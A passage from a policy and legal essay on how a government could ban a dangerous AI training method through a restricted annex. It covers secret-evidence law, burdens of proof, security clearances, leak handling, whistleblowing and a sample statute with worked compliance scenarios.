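Austria, Poland and Britain had asked the Court, if it found the regulation invalid, to preserve the existing measures until the Commission replaced them. The Court refused to let the annex keep binding individuals in the meantime. A regulator that relied on an unpublished list of training methods could likewise lose the power to enforce the whole list in a single day.

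### The gist of a closed case

British courts have had to decide how much the government must tell people about secret evidence against them. From 2005, the government could impose control orders on terrorism suspects without convicting them of a crime. An order might include a curfew and limits on whom the suspect could meet. Judges reviewed the orders partly in closed hearings, which suspects and their own lawyers could not attend. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, read the secret evidence and argued on the suspect's behalf. After reading it, the advocate needed the court's permission to speak to the suspect, and so might be unable to ask whether the suspect had an alibi.

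In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that suspects under control orders must learn enough about the allegations to instruct their special advocates effectively. The government may withhold sources and details, but it may not rely mainly on secret evidence if it has told the suspect only general assertions. The judges followed a recent European Court of Human Rights decision that Lord Hoffmann thought was wrong but felt obliged to apply. The government later revoked some control orders rather than disclose more.

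A summary of the allegations, or gist, should often be easier to provide in a Method M case than in a terrorism case, because the developer already knows what it trained. The regulator could say that on 9 May the company began a run above D FLOP using the data and training signal described in an order of 12 March. This would give the company a date and specific conduct to dispute, without telling it anything about the method that was not already in its own filing.

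A gist would be harder to write for a company that had changed its training signal and denied that the new one was a version of A, because the company would need the annex's definition to argue the point. A special advocate could read the definition but might not understand it, so the law should also provide an independent machine learning expert who has clearance.

British courts don't always require the government to disclose a gist of its secret evidence. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who claimed discrimination after losing his security clearance had no absolute right to one. A company disputing the refusal of one training run might similarly get less information than a person under curfew.

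### Secrets in front of a jury

American prosecutors can't win a conviction in a closed hearing of this kind. The defendant has a right to be tried in public, to answer the evidence the jury sees and to have the jury decide every element of the crime. If the crime is "running a configuration listed in the Annex", the jury has to learn what the annex lists.

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 (CIPA) sets out how courts handle secrets in criminal cases. The defence tells the court which classified information it expects to disclose, and the judge decides in a closed hearing what the defence may use. The government can offer a summary instead, or admit the fact that the information would prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence. If it doesn't, and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure,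 the judge normally dismisses the charge or imposes a lesser sanction on the prosecution. Defence lawyers with security clearances can read the material but often can't discuss it with their clients.

Congress wanted to reduce "graymail", in which defendants threaten to reveal secrets unless prosecutors drop the case. Prosecutors still face this pressure even when nobody makes a threat. In 1989 a judge dismissed the charges against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief accused of lying about arms supplies to Nicaraguan rebels. The Attorney General had refused to let the defence disclose classified information, some of which was already widely known. In 2009 prosecutors dropped a case against two former lobbyists for the pro-Israel group AIPAC, partly because a trial would probably have revealed secrets.

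CIPA deals with secret evidence and does not provide for a crime with a secret definition. A judge might let jurors read the annex entry while lawyers called it "Configuration 1" in open court, but the jurors, who don't need clearances, would then know Method M. The offence of carrying out a training run without approval or after a refusal mostly avoids this problem. Jurors would decide how large the run was, whether it went ahead and what the defendant knew, and would not have to learn why the regulator objected.

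The defendant may still argue that the refusal was a mistake. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court let Congress require that challenges to wartime price controls be brought in a special court, not in criminal trials. But in *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), it held that prosecutors could not rely on a deportation order when the defendants had been denied an effective chance to ask a court to review it.

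An AI law should therefore provide a quick appeal against every refusal, heard by a judge who can read the annex, with security-cleared lawyers representing the developer. Both sides could argue about the secret during that appeal, so a later jury would not need to hear it. *Yakus* was a wartime case, though, and a court might not extend it to AI.

### Civil orders and criminal charges

| | Civil order to stop a run | Criminal charge |
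|---|---|---|
| What the government must show | Often only a reasonable basis in the evidence | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt |
| Who decides | The regulator, then a judge | A jury, unless the defendant waives it |
| Secret evidence | A judge may read it privately | The defendant must be able to answer what the jury sees |
| What the developer must have known | Nothing before the order arrives | The approval rule or the order |

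A civil order suits a first mistake because it can stop a training run without proof of bad intent. Criminal charges are more useful against someone who ignores the order. Fines are less straightforward. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury trial when the US financial regulator seeks to fine them for fraud. An AI regulator might face the same objection if it planned to impose large fines in its own hearings, using secret evidence.

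### Who has to prove the danger

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in the US Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. This requirement would protect developers from an agency acting on a mistaken suspicion. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such protection after the Commerce Department's letter in June.

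Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to be licensed. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

The main difficulty for a ban on a training method is the word "imminent". The dangerous model does not exist before a run of Method M starts. Training might take months, and someone would then have to misuse the result. If a judge waited until the catastrophe was imminent, someone might already have copied the model.

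A better burden would depend on the cost of a mistake in each direction. Let p be the chance that a run is dangerous, H the harm if it goes ahead, and L the loss from stopping a harmless run. Stopping the run is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (L + H)

Suppose a dangerous training method would cause $200 million in harm. If a thirty-day hold on a safe method would cost $2 million, a 1% chance that the method is dangerous is enough to justify the hold. If a permanent ban on a safe method would cost $100 million, the chance has to be above 33%. The government should therefore need stronger evidence for a longer order.

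The formula has the same weakness as Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case, because a large enough H justifies stopping almost anything. A statute could limit this by requiring specific evidence, such as a test result or a match with an annex entry, no matter how great the alleged harm is.

Each side should also have to prove only what it can. Under the licensing schemes that Mark and Scher describe, a company must show that its product is safe before the government approves it. But a developer who can't read the annex can't show that a planned run falls outside it. The developer should have to prove what its run contains, since it has the code and data. The regulator should have to prove that the run matches an entry and that it had good evidence for adding that entry.

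The law could allow a two-week hold on reasonable suspicion. To extend it, the regulator would have to persuade a judge that a match was more likely than not. A prison sentence would require a jury to find beyond reasonable doubt that the developer had knowingly gone ahead without approval or defied an order.

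## Who may read the restricted text, what that costs, and when it ends

Some people outside the regulator have to read the restricted annex, at least the judges who hear appeals and the staff who check training plans at each laboratory. Each additional reader makes it less likely that a laboratory will run Method M by accident, but more likely that the annex will leak. The drafter therefore has to decide who needs the exact wording and who can work from instructions that omit it.

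### Who needs the exact words

| Person | What the job requires | Access to the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer planning a run | A yes or no on each configuration | None, except for a few reviewers at each laboratory |
| Company lawyer | The public rule and any order the company has received | One cleared lawyer, if the company appeals |
| Cloud provider | The size threshold and a broad description of customers to report | None |
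| Inspector or outside auditor | The ability to recognise signal A in unfamiliar code | Full entry |
| Judge or special advocate | The ability to test whether a run matches an entry | Full entry, for that case |
| Foreign regulator | The ability to refuse the same run at home | Full entry, if the country has a matching ban and can protect the text |

Foreign regulators are the hardest case. If Canadian regulators don't know which training methods the United States prohibits, a company refused there can rent chips in Toronto. But a regulator that receives the entry may pass it to its own country's intelligence agencies or laboratories. Conner notes a similar uncertainty in Executive Order 14409 about whether developers may share models with other governments. A statute on training methods should name the official who can share an entry, and forbid sharing until the other government has agreed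 not to pass it on.

### Eight months for a clearance

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site. Investigators took 97 of the 243 days, and officials then took 126 to decide.

Some official figures for vetting times are much lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for high-risk cases, but this covers only the investigation and excludes the slowest tenth of cases. The underlying records are also unreliable. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide from a job board, cites a December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, which found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate. A laboratory should plan for vetting to take eight months, though the actual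 time may differ.

The checks themselves are cheap. From October 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of them, charges the Defense Department $6,240 for a Top Secret check and $735 for a Secret one, including the decision on whether to grant clearance, plus $7.90 a month to monitor each person afterwards (DCSA, 2025). Checking six reviewers at each of ten laboratories would cost about $374,000 for Top Secret or $44,000 for Secret.

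Waiting for clearances costs far more. A company that pays $2 million a month for chips and can't use them until its reviewers are cleared would lose $16 million in eight months. By then the secret might be worth little, since competitors may match a commercial method's results within three to ten months. The government should therefore clear each laboratory's reviewers when the statute passes, before the annex has any entries. Interim clearances can shorten the wait, but reviewers would then read about Method M before investigators had finished checking them.

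### Briefing a laboratory with foreign staff

Foreign nationals normally can't get a US clearance, and no public figure shows how many of them train frontier models. The available figures measure something slightly different:

- Non-citizens earned 59% of AI-relevant doctorates from US universities in 2022, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025).
- The Economist sampled 600 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the largest in the field. About 35% of the authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, and about as many had one from the United States.
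- Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* used a larger sample from the same conference and found that the Chinese-educated share of US-based researchers had risen four points since 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the 2022 share at 38%, which implies about 42% now.

Someone with a Chinese degree isn't necessarily a Chinese citizen, and some of these researchers have since become Americans. Conference authors may also differ from laboratory staff. The Economist found that 15% of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Chinese degree, but the list included marketing and design staff. A laboratory should therefore count its own staff rather than rely on these figures.

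Suppose a training team has 40 engineers, 16 of them foreign nationals. The laboratory can easily find six reviewers among the other 24. But those reviewers may need help to judge whether an unusual signal is a version of signal A, and if the laboratory's two experts on A are both Chinese citizens, asking them would reveal the entry. Executive Order 12968 of 1995 lets agencies grant limited access to foreigners with special expertise, but only to information that the United States would release to their own country. This exception might cover a Canadian expert but not a Chinese one.

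*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that laboratories can protect national security by vetting people according to risk, without excluding foreigners. The regulator could vet readers this way for a less sensitive document that lists the wider class of 24 combinations, and show the exact entry only to people with clearances.

A clearance requirement does much more damage if it applies to the work as well as the text. In December 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) described a Reuters report that the NSA was considering rules that could require clearances for AI research on cryptography and give the agency a first look at the findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. If a statute on Method M required a clearance from everyone who used A or B, many engineers would have to stop doing harmless work. The statute should require clearances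 only for reading the annex, and state that this requirement does not justify a company's refusal to hire foreigners.

### How many readers are too many

The best number of readers depends on how much each one helps. In the earlier case, where few people know the danger, specific wording cuts a laboratory's chance of error over two years from 10% to 2%, but raises a hostile builder's chance of success over the same period from 5% to 25%.

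Now suppose that the avoidable part of the laboratory's risk halves with every 15 readers, since the regulator briefs the most useful people first. At the same leak rate as before, each reader has about a 0.2% chance of leaking the text over two years. A leak helps the hostile builder as much as publication would. With n readers, the added risk in percentage points is

2 + 8 × 0.5^(n/15) + 20 × (1 − 0.998ⁿ)

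| Readers | Laboratory errs | Chance of a leak | Rise in hostile builder's chance | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0% | 0 points | 10.0 points |
| 15 | 6.0% | 3.0% | 0.6 points | 6.6 points |
| 45 | 3.0% | 8.6% | 1.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 60 | 2.5% | 11.3% | 2.3 points | 4.8 points |
| 120 | 2.0% | 21.4% | 4.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 300 | 2.0% | 45.2% | 9.0 points | 11.0 points |

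The total is lowest at about 50 readers, but anything from 40 to 65 is nearly as good. Briefing 300 would be worse than briefing nobody. The result is very sensitive to the leak rate, which nobody knows. If each reader were ten times as likely to leak, briefing even one would do more harm than good, and the regulator should rely entirely on advance rulings.

The formula also treats readers as independent, but six people at one laboratory share a building and a network, so one intruder could get everything they have. AI companies seem to take theft seriously. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025. Keeping the annex in one secure room per laboratory, with no copies elsewhere, may reduce the risk more than removing a few names from the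 list.

### Who loses

Small companies are at a disadvantage because they have no cleared staff, and they can't get a company clearance unless a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors them. An open-source project may not even have an employer to brief. Its contributors live in many countries and discuss their work in public, so refusing one of its training runs gives the public a clue about what the annex contains.

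Universities would struggle too. Many don't allow classified research on campus, and the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* reports that 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields come from abroad. A professor with a clearance could read the annex but couldn't explain to most of the group why an experiment had to stop.

Even with a licence to run Method M, safety researchers could not publish how it works, so few outsiders could check their results. The regulator could let them publish defences that work without knowledge of A or B, and pay a second cleared group to repeat the experiments.

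A defender of the secret rule can reply that a narrow ban stops far less work. Suppose small developers plan 960 runs a year above D, spread evenly over the 480 combinations of signals in F and data in G. A public ban on the whole class would require a licence for all 960, while a secret ban on A with B would stop only the two runs that use that combination.

This reply leaves out the cost of asking whether a run is legal. A developer outside the class already knows that under the public rule, but under the secret rule every developer whose run exceeds D has to file. If a licence application costs $5,000 to prepare and a short filing costs $500, the public rule costs developers $4.8 million a year, and the secret rule is cheaper only if fewer than 9,600 runs a year exceed D. The secret rule compares better when D is high and rulings are quick.

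### Rudesill's rules for secret law

In *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government*, a later summary of a 2015 study of American secret law, the Ohio State University law professor Dakota Rudesill counted 68 statutes over 36 years that appear to give legal force to 94 classified addenda. None of the addenda had become public. That is an encouraging sign that restricted legal text can stay secret, but most of the addenda concern funding for intelligence programmes, and their readers have little commercial reason to use what they learn.

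Just Security's *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law* sets out five conditions under which Rudesill would tolerate some secret law. Two limit what secret law may contain. Public law must always prevail, so secret law may restrict the government's powers but not extend them. Secret law also may not create crimes or impose duties on the public. A restricted annex that directly forbids private training runs breaks this second condition. An annex that only tells examiners which applications to refuse comes closer to meeting it, though a refused company could fairly object that its options still depend on secret text. Any order to keep a method secret would need a basis in public law.

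Rudesill also wants a public notice for every new secret law, giving the law's subject, the agencies concerned and the expiry date. A separate notice for each new entry in the annex would reveal when the government had learned something, so the regulator should instead publish a single notice for the whole annex on each fixed revision date.

Secret laws should also expire after about four years unless current officials renew them, and several bodies should check them, including Congress, which should see them all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies weak review in Executive Order 14409, under which the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standard, since they have staff with security clearances and don't depend on AI developers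 for money. Such a centre could also check each annex entry before it took effect.

### Why the annex will tend to grow

Officials who release a dangerous secret may lose their careers, but few suffer for classifying too much. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information didn't need to be classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said the same of three-quarters of the classified material he had read. Both figures are impressions, but they come from people who had read a great deal of such material.

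The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, monitors how agencies classify information. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears appeals, and has released at least part of the material in most of the cases it has decided. This shows that a second reader often disagrees with the first, but not that most classification is wrong, because people appeal the decisions they find most doubtful.

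Executive Order 13526 lets authorised readers challenge a classification without retaliation, and take the challenge to the panel if the agency hasn't answered within 120 days. An AI statute should give laboratory reviewers the same right, because they may be the first to notice that a conference paper has described Method M. It should also let them go to the panel sooner, since 120 days is a long time in AI research.

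### When to open the text

Three tests could end the secrecy:

- **Independent publication.** Someone who has not read the annex publishes the combination of A with B and evidence that it produces Z. A paper that mentions A and B separately doesn't count.
- **A fixed date.** The entry expires after one year unless the regulator renews it in writing. After four years, renewal also needs the agreement of an outside panel.
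- **A finding that secrecy no longer helps.** The regulator opens the entry when a repeat of the disclosure test favours publication.

If the regulator opened an entry the day after a paper appeared, everyone would know that the paper was right. Except in an emergency, the regulator should wait for the next fixed revision date and open the entry together with any others that are due.

The drafter also has to separate the end of secrecy from the end of the ban. Once the text is public, Method M should usually stay illegal under an ordinary published rule. If the regulator forgets to renew an entry, the law shouldn't automatically make a dangerous method public. It would be safer for the entry to lose its legal force while the text stays secret until someone reviews it. Anyone planning a large training run would still have to file, which would give the regulator a chance to notice its mistake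 and renew the entry.

### After a leak

A regulator should announce its "no comment" policy before any leak. When a post describing Method M appears, officials should change nothing that outsiders can see, including the date of the next revision.

Officials need to find out privately whether the post is accurate, how many people have read it and where it came from. The regulator can make the source easier to trace by giving each laboratory a copy with slightly different wording, such as "applied to" in one and "used with" in another. The legal content must be identical, or companies would be under different bans. Meanwhile, inspectors can look more closely at large unexplained clusters of chips, and officials can brief the congressional committees in a closed session.

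Prosecuting the leaker could confirm that the leak is real, so the government might have to wait until the entry is made public, or only withdraw the leaker's access. The regulator should publish the entry once enough competent builders have seen the leaked post.

### Reporting a violation without describing it

An engineer who sees colleagues running Method M can't explain the problem to a journalist without revealing how the method works. The law should give her another place to report it, and let her report without knowing what the annex contains. An inspector can act on a statement such as "My company started a run above D on 9 May and never filed it." A reviewer who has read the annex can cite the entry number and the company's filing.

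Complaints about the regulator need a separate route. If officials use the annex to favour one company or to hide their own mistakes, a reader should be able to report it to an independent inspector general or a congressional committee with cleared staff. Both routes should protect people who had reasonable grounds but turn out to be wrong, and override any confidentiality agreement with an employer.

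A company or agency can punish someone by withdrawing access to the annex, so protection from dismissal isn't enough. Foreign staff who lose their jobs also risk losing their right to stay in the country. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the US government has proposed ending the 60 days that workers on H-1B visas, a common visa for skilled staff, may stay after losing a job. Few people in that position would report their employer. A statute could let them stay and work elsewhere while the regulator investigates.

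## A sample ban drafted from start to finish

The draft in this section bans Method M, which applies training signal A to data of type B above C FLOP, without naming A, B or C in public. It assumes a US regulator headed by a Secretary.

### The disclosure test

The drafter begins by writing down the inputs, all of which are invented here:

- Nine people in one company and two officials know that Method M is dangerous.
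- Experts already worry in public about ability Z, so the law can name it.
- C is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At MIRI's prices, a run of that size costs about $3 million.
- About fifty people, most of them at ten licensed laboratories, will read some version of the annex.
- A dangerous model does equal harm whoever builds it.

| Wording | Hostile builder succeeds within two years | Laboratory errs within two years | Total |
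|---|---|---|---|
| Vague public ban | 5% | 10% | 15 points |
| Specific public ban | 25% | 2% | 27 points |
| Public text with a restricted annex | 8% | 3% | 11 points |

Of the 8%, six points come from the public text, which confirms that Z is attainable, and about two come from the risk that a reader leaks the annex. The annex is the best choice on these figures, but only if advance rulings prevent most accidents. If laboratories still made mistakes 7% of the time, the annex would do no better than the vague ban and would cost much more to run.

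### The public text

> **1. Prohibited result.** No person shall train an AI model intending it to have ability Z, or keep, use or share a model knowing that it has ability Z. The regulator may license research on defences.
>
> **2. Registration.** Anyone planning a training run of more than 10²³ FLOP must first register it, describing the data, training signal, model design and size. Successive runs on one model count as a single run. Computation that generates training data counts towards the total.
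>
> **3. Advance ruling.** No person shall start or continue a run covered by clause 2 unless a ruling allows it. A ruling covers the registered plan and any small changes it lists. The regulator shall rule on the thirtieth day after registration. It may hold a run for fourteen more days on reasonable suspicion, and for longer only with a judge's permission. It may refuse a run only if the run is likely to produce a model with ability Z. A refusal must cite the developer's own filing, state how far the refusal extends, and explain how to comply and appeal.
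>
> **4. Restricted annex.** The Secretary may list, in a restricted annex, configurations that examiners must treat as likely to produce ability Z. Each entry requires written evidence and the agreement of a second agency, and lapses after one year unless the Secretary renews it. The Secretary may not delegate this power. The regulator shall issue a new version every January and July, whether or not the entries have changed. The annex alone imposes no duty on any developer.
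>
> **5. Discoveries.** Anyone who finds that a model has ability Z, or that a larger run would probably produce it, must stop the work and tell the regulator within seven days. Making the discovery is not an offence.
>
> **6. Silence.** A judge may forbid a person to disclose how to produce ability Z if disclosure would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to one year, and the regulator shall compensate the person.
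>
> **7. State of mind and penalties.** Breaking clause 1 carries up to twenty years in prison. A person who starts or continues a run knowing that it needs a ruling and has none, or that the regulator has refused it, faces up to five years in prison. For any other breach of clauses 2, 3 or 5, the regulator may order the person to stop, and a court may impose a fine of up to twice the cost of the run. Nobody is liable for relying on a ruling that later proves mistaken.
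>
> **8. Appeal.** A developer may appeal against a refusal before a judge who can read the annex. Lawyers with security clearances shall represent the developer, and the judge shall decide within 21 days. If a court strikes down one clause, the others remain in force.

The registration level, 10²³ FLOP, has already been proposed publicly as a training limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by Bilge that would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and another by Miotti and Wasil that would put that limit at 10²⁴. A builder who sees 10²³ in the statute can't tell whether it came from a secret test or from someone else's proposal. The registration level is also one-thirtieth of C, so C has room to fall as training methods improve without dropping below it.

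Clause 3 adapts a procedure that the Commerce Department uses for internet-connected cars. A company unsure whether a deal is legal can ask the department's Bureau of Industry and Security for an advisory opinion. The company must have a direct financial interest in the answer, name the parties and supply enough technical detail for officials to check the deal. Those conditions would discourage people from probing the annex with invented plans. The bureau has 60 days to answer but can notify the company that it needs more time. The sample ban requires an answer sooner and makes asking compulsory.

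The ban on delegation in clause 4 comes from the Energy Department's rule on private nuclear discoveries, which forbids the Secretary and Deputy Secretary from passing the decision to anyone else. CustomsMobile's *Can information generated by private entities* reproduces the rule.

The penalties follow US export law with some changes. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, only willful violations can lead to prison, for up to twenty years. Civil fines can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, after a hearing within the agency. The sample instead leaves fines to a court because of the right to a jury. Its last sentence resembles a defence in Maine Legislature's *Ignorance or mistake*, which protects people who reasonably relied on an incorrect official statement.

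### What goes in the annex

Examiners need to recognise Method M but not carry it out, so the entry should name signal A and data type B, describe the variants that count as each, and give a size above which examiners must refuse the run. That size should be 10²⁴ FLOP rather than the exact figure, C, so that C stays hidden. The entry should also list a few similar but harmless configurations, because examiners will see these far more often than Method M.

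The entry should leave out the training program's settings, the data sources, the order of the steps and the government's test results. The regulator can keep the test results in a separate file for the Secretary, the second agency and any judge who hears an appeal.

Reviewers at the licensed laboratories would get a different sheet, which would list the wider class of 24 combinations, including A and B, with instructions to send any match to the regulator. The laboratories' licences, not the annex, would require reviewers to keep the sheet secret.

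### Three developers

**The licensed laboratory** registers a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that applies signal A to ordinary data, and the regulator allows it. Two months later progress stalls, and an engineer adds data of type B. The engineer knows the approved plan but has never seen the sheet. The ruling lists some small changes that need no new filing, an idea from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A new type of data is not on the list, so the laboratory has to stop and register again. Export law similarly requires anyone who has made a statement to the Commerce Department about a licence to report a material change immediately.

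If the engineer honestly thought the change was minor, prison would be unfair. The laboratory could still face a fine, because it had reviewers whose job was to catch such changes. The run would cost about $10 million at MIRI's prices, so the maximum fine is $20 million. A court should impose much less if the laboratory reported the mistake itself. A reviewer who recognised the combination and let the run continue without a ruling has committed the crime in clause 7.

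**The university group** applies A to B in a run of 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the registration level, while studying something else. A routine test shows a trace of Z that grows quickly with model size. The group had no duty to file anything before this result, but clause 5 now requires it to stop and report.

US biologists already work under a similar rule in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), which followed the 2025 order on gain-of-function research. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, a lead researcher whose work may meet the policy's definition must halt it immediately and notify a university contact, a review body and the funding agency. Three notifications would be too many for Method M. The group should report directly to the regulator and tell the university only that it has paused a project.

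No one should be penalized for the discovery, or for a seminar that a student gave before anyone understood the result. The group could be fined if it hid the finding. Losing federal grants might also be fair, as under the order on gain-of-function research. Prison would be appropriate only if someone deliberately built a larger model to get Z, started a run that they knew needed a ruling, or defied a judge's order to stay silent.

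**The open-source developer** has 500 donated H100 chips and plans to apply A to B in a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about three months at full speed. She has never heard of the annex, and she hasn't registered because she thinks the law covers only companies. After five weeks, the cloud provider reports an unusually large run and the regulator orders her to stop. By then the model has had about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, half of C, so it doesn't yet have ability Z.

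She has broken clauses 2 and 3 but committed no crime, because she didn't know that she needed a ruling. Australian law would be stricter about the duty to register. *Mistake or ignorance of subordinate legislation*, from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, explains that ignorance of a regulation is a defence only if copies were unavailable and the person could not have learned its content through due diligence. She could have read clause 2 online. The sample is more lenient because a volunteer has no compliance department, and a stop order already removes the danger. A court could fairly impose at most a small fine for a first mistake, but she could face five years if she carried on after the order.

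The order can truthfully give the missing registration as its reason, which reveals nothing about A or B. But if she then registers and the regulator refuses the run, everyone who follows the project will notice. Her code is already public, so the refusal could lead to a leak.

### Changing one assumption at a time

**The method leaks.** If most builders haven't noticed the leaked description, a hostile builder's chance might rise from 8% to 15%. Publishing the entry would then add ten points to that risk and reduce accidents by only one, so the regulator should stay silent. Once every competent builder believes the leak, the chance is 25% with or without publication. Clause 4 should then give up the entry, and the legislature should add a public clause:

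> No person shall carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP that applies training signal A to data of type B.

Clause 7 would need a matching offence for people who knowingly break it. Any silence orders about Method M should end, since they no longer protect anything.

**If rediscovery takes three months**, secrecy helps for only an eighth of the two-year period. If the risk builds up evenly, the annex's advantage over specific wording against hostile builders falls from 17 points to about two, while publication would still prevent one point of accidents. The two options are then close to tied, and such a short period of secrecy doesn't justify a year-long entry. In clause 4, the drafter should shorten entries to three months, schedule revisions every quarter, and require the Secretary to publish the entry unless new evidence shows that secrecy still helps. Silence orders under clause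 6 should be just as short. The regulator would also have to rely on people who already have clearances, because new reviewers could not get theirs in time.

**A court orders disclosure.** The effect depends on who sees the entry. If a judge orders the regulator to show it to a developer whose own filing combined A with B, the regulator can comply without changing the law. The developer learns the 10²⁴ limit and the list of variants, but it had already found the combination itself.

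An order to publish the annex would be much more damaging. A court might make the government either publish the annex or stop using it to refuse runs. In that case, the government should abandon clause 4 and ask the legislature for a public class rule requiring a licence for every run above 10²³ FLOP that applies a signal in family F to data in category G. That would hide Method M among 480 combinations, but runs using the other 479 would need licences too.

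### A checklist for a real draft

1. **What does each noun and number teach a builder?** Mark every word that identifies data, a training signal, a design or a quantity, and find out where it came from.

2. **Can an honest engineer tell what to do next?** The engineer needs either a clear prohibition or someone who must answer the question. A phrase such as "could lead to" superintelligence, from the Sanders and Casar bill, provides neither.

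3. **Does the ban cover models that people already use?** If it does, the legislature should say so openly and set a date for withdrawing them.

4. **What must the accused have known?** A Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki would fine violators at least $1 million for each day of a violation, and its penalty clause mentions no state of mind. The Sanders and Casar bill requires only recklessness. Knowledge is a safer requirement for any crime that depends on restricted text.

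5. **Who can change the rule alone?** According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the Sanders and Casar bill would give the head of a new department total authority to define "advanced" AI and adjust the threshold. Look for a second signature, or an expiry date like the thirty days in the draft treaty.

6. **Does the secret text forbid anything by itself?** If so, a European court will probably refuse to enforce it against individuals, and an American prosecutor will have to show how the defendant knew its terms.

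7. **Who may sign an order to a single company?** Under eCFR's *“Is-informed” notices*, only a named senior official at Commerce, or someone that official designates, may authorise such a notice under the rules on connected cars. A draft that lets any inspector issue one invites mistakes.

8. **Could a developer get under the size limit on paper?** Check for split runs and artificial training data. Scher and colleagues also close a gap in the arithmetic: they count either the total operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher, so nobody can halve the total by using less precise numbers.

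9. **What happens when the regulator is late?** The draft should state whether silence counts as approval or refusal. If it counts as refusal, the developer needs a judge who can force an answer.

10. **Where does an accidental discoverer go?** A draft that punishes the discovery gives researchers a reason to hide it. One that sends the report through several committees spreads the method.

11. **Has anyone independent compared the refusal with the secret entry?** A judge should do this on appeal, before a criminal trial begins, and should check the evidence for the entry as well as the match.

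12. **Who has to act for the secrecy to continue?** An official should have to renew each entry in writing.

13. **What is left if a court removes one clause?** Read the draft again without its restrictions on speech, then without its annex. The registration duty and the power to stop a run should still work both times.
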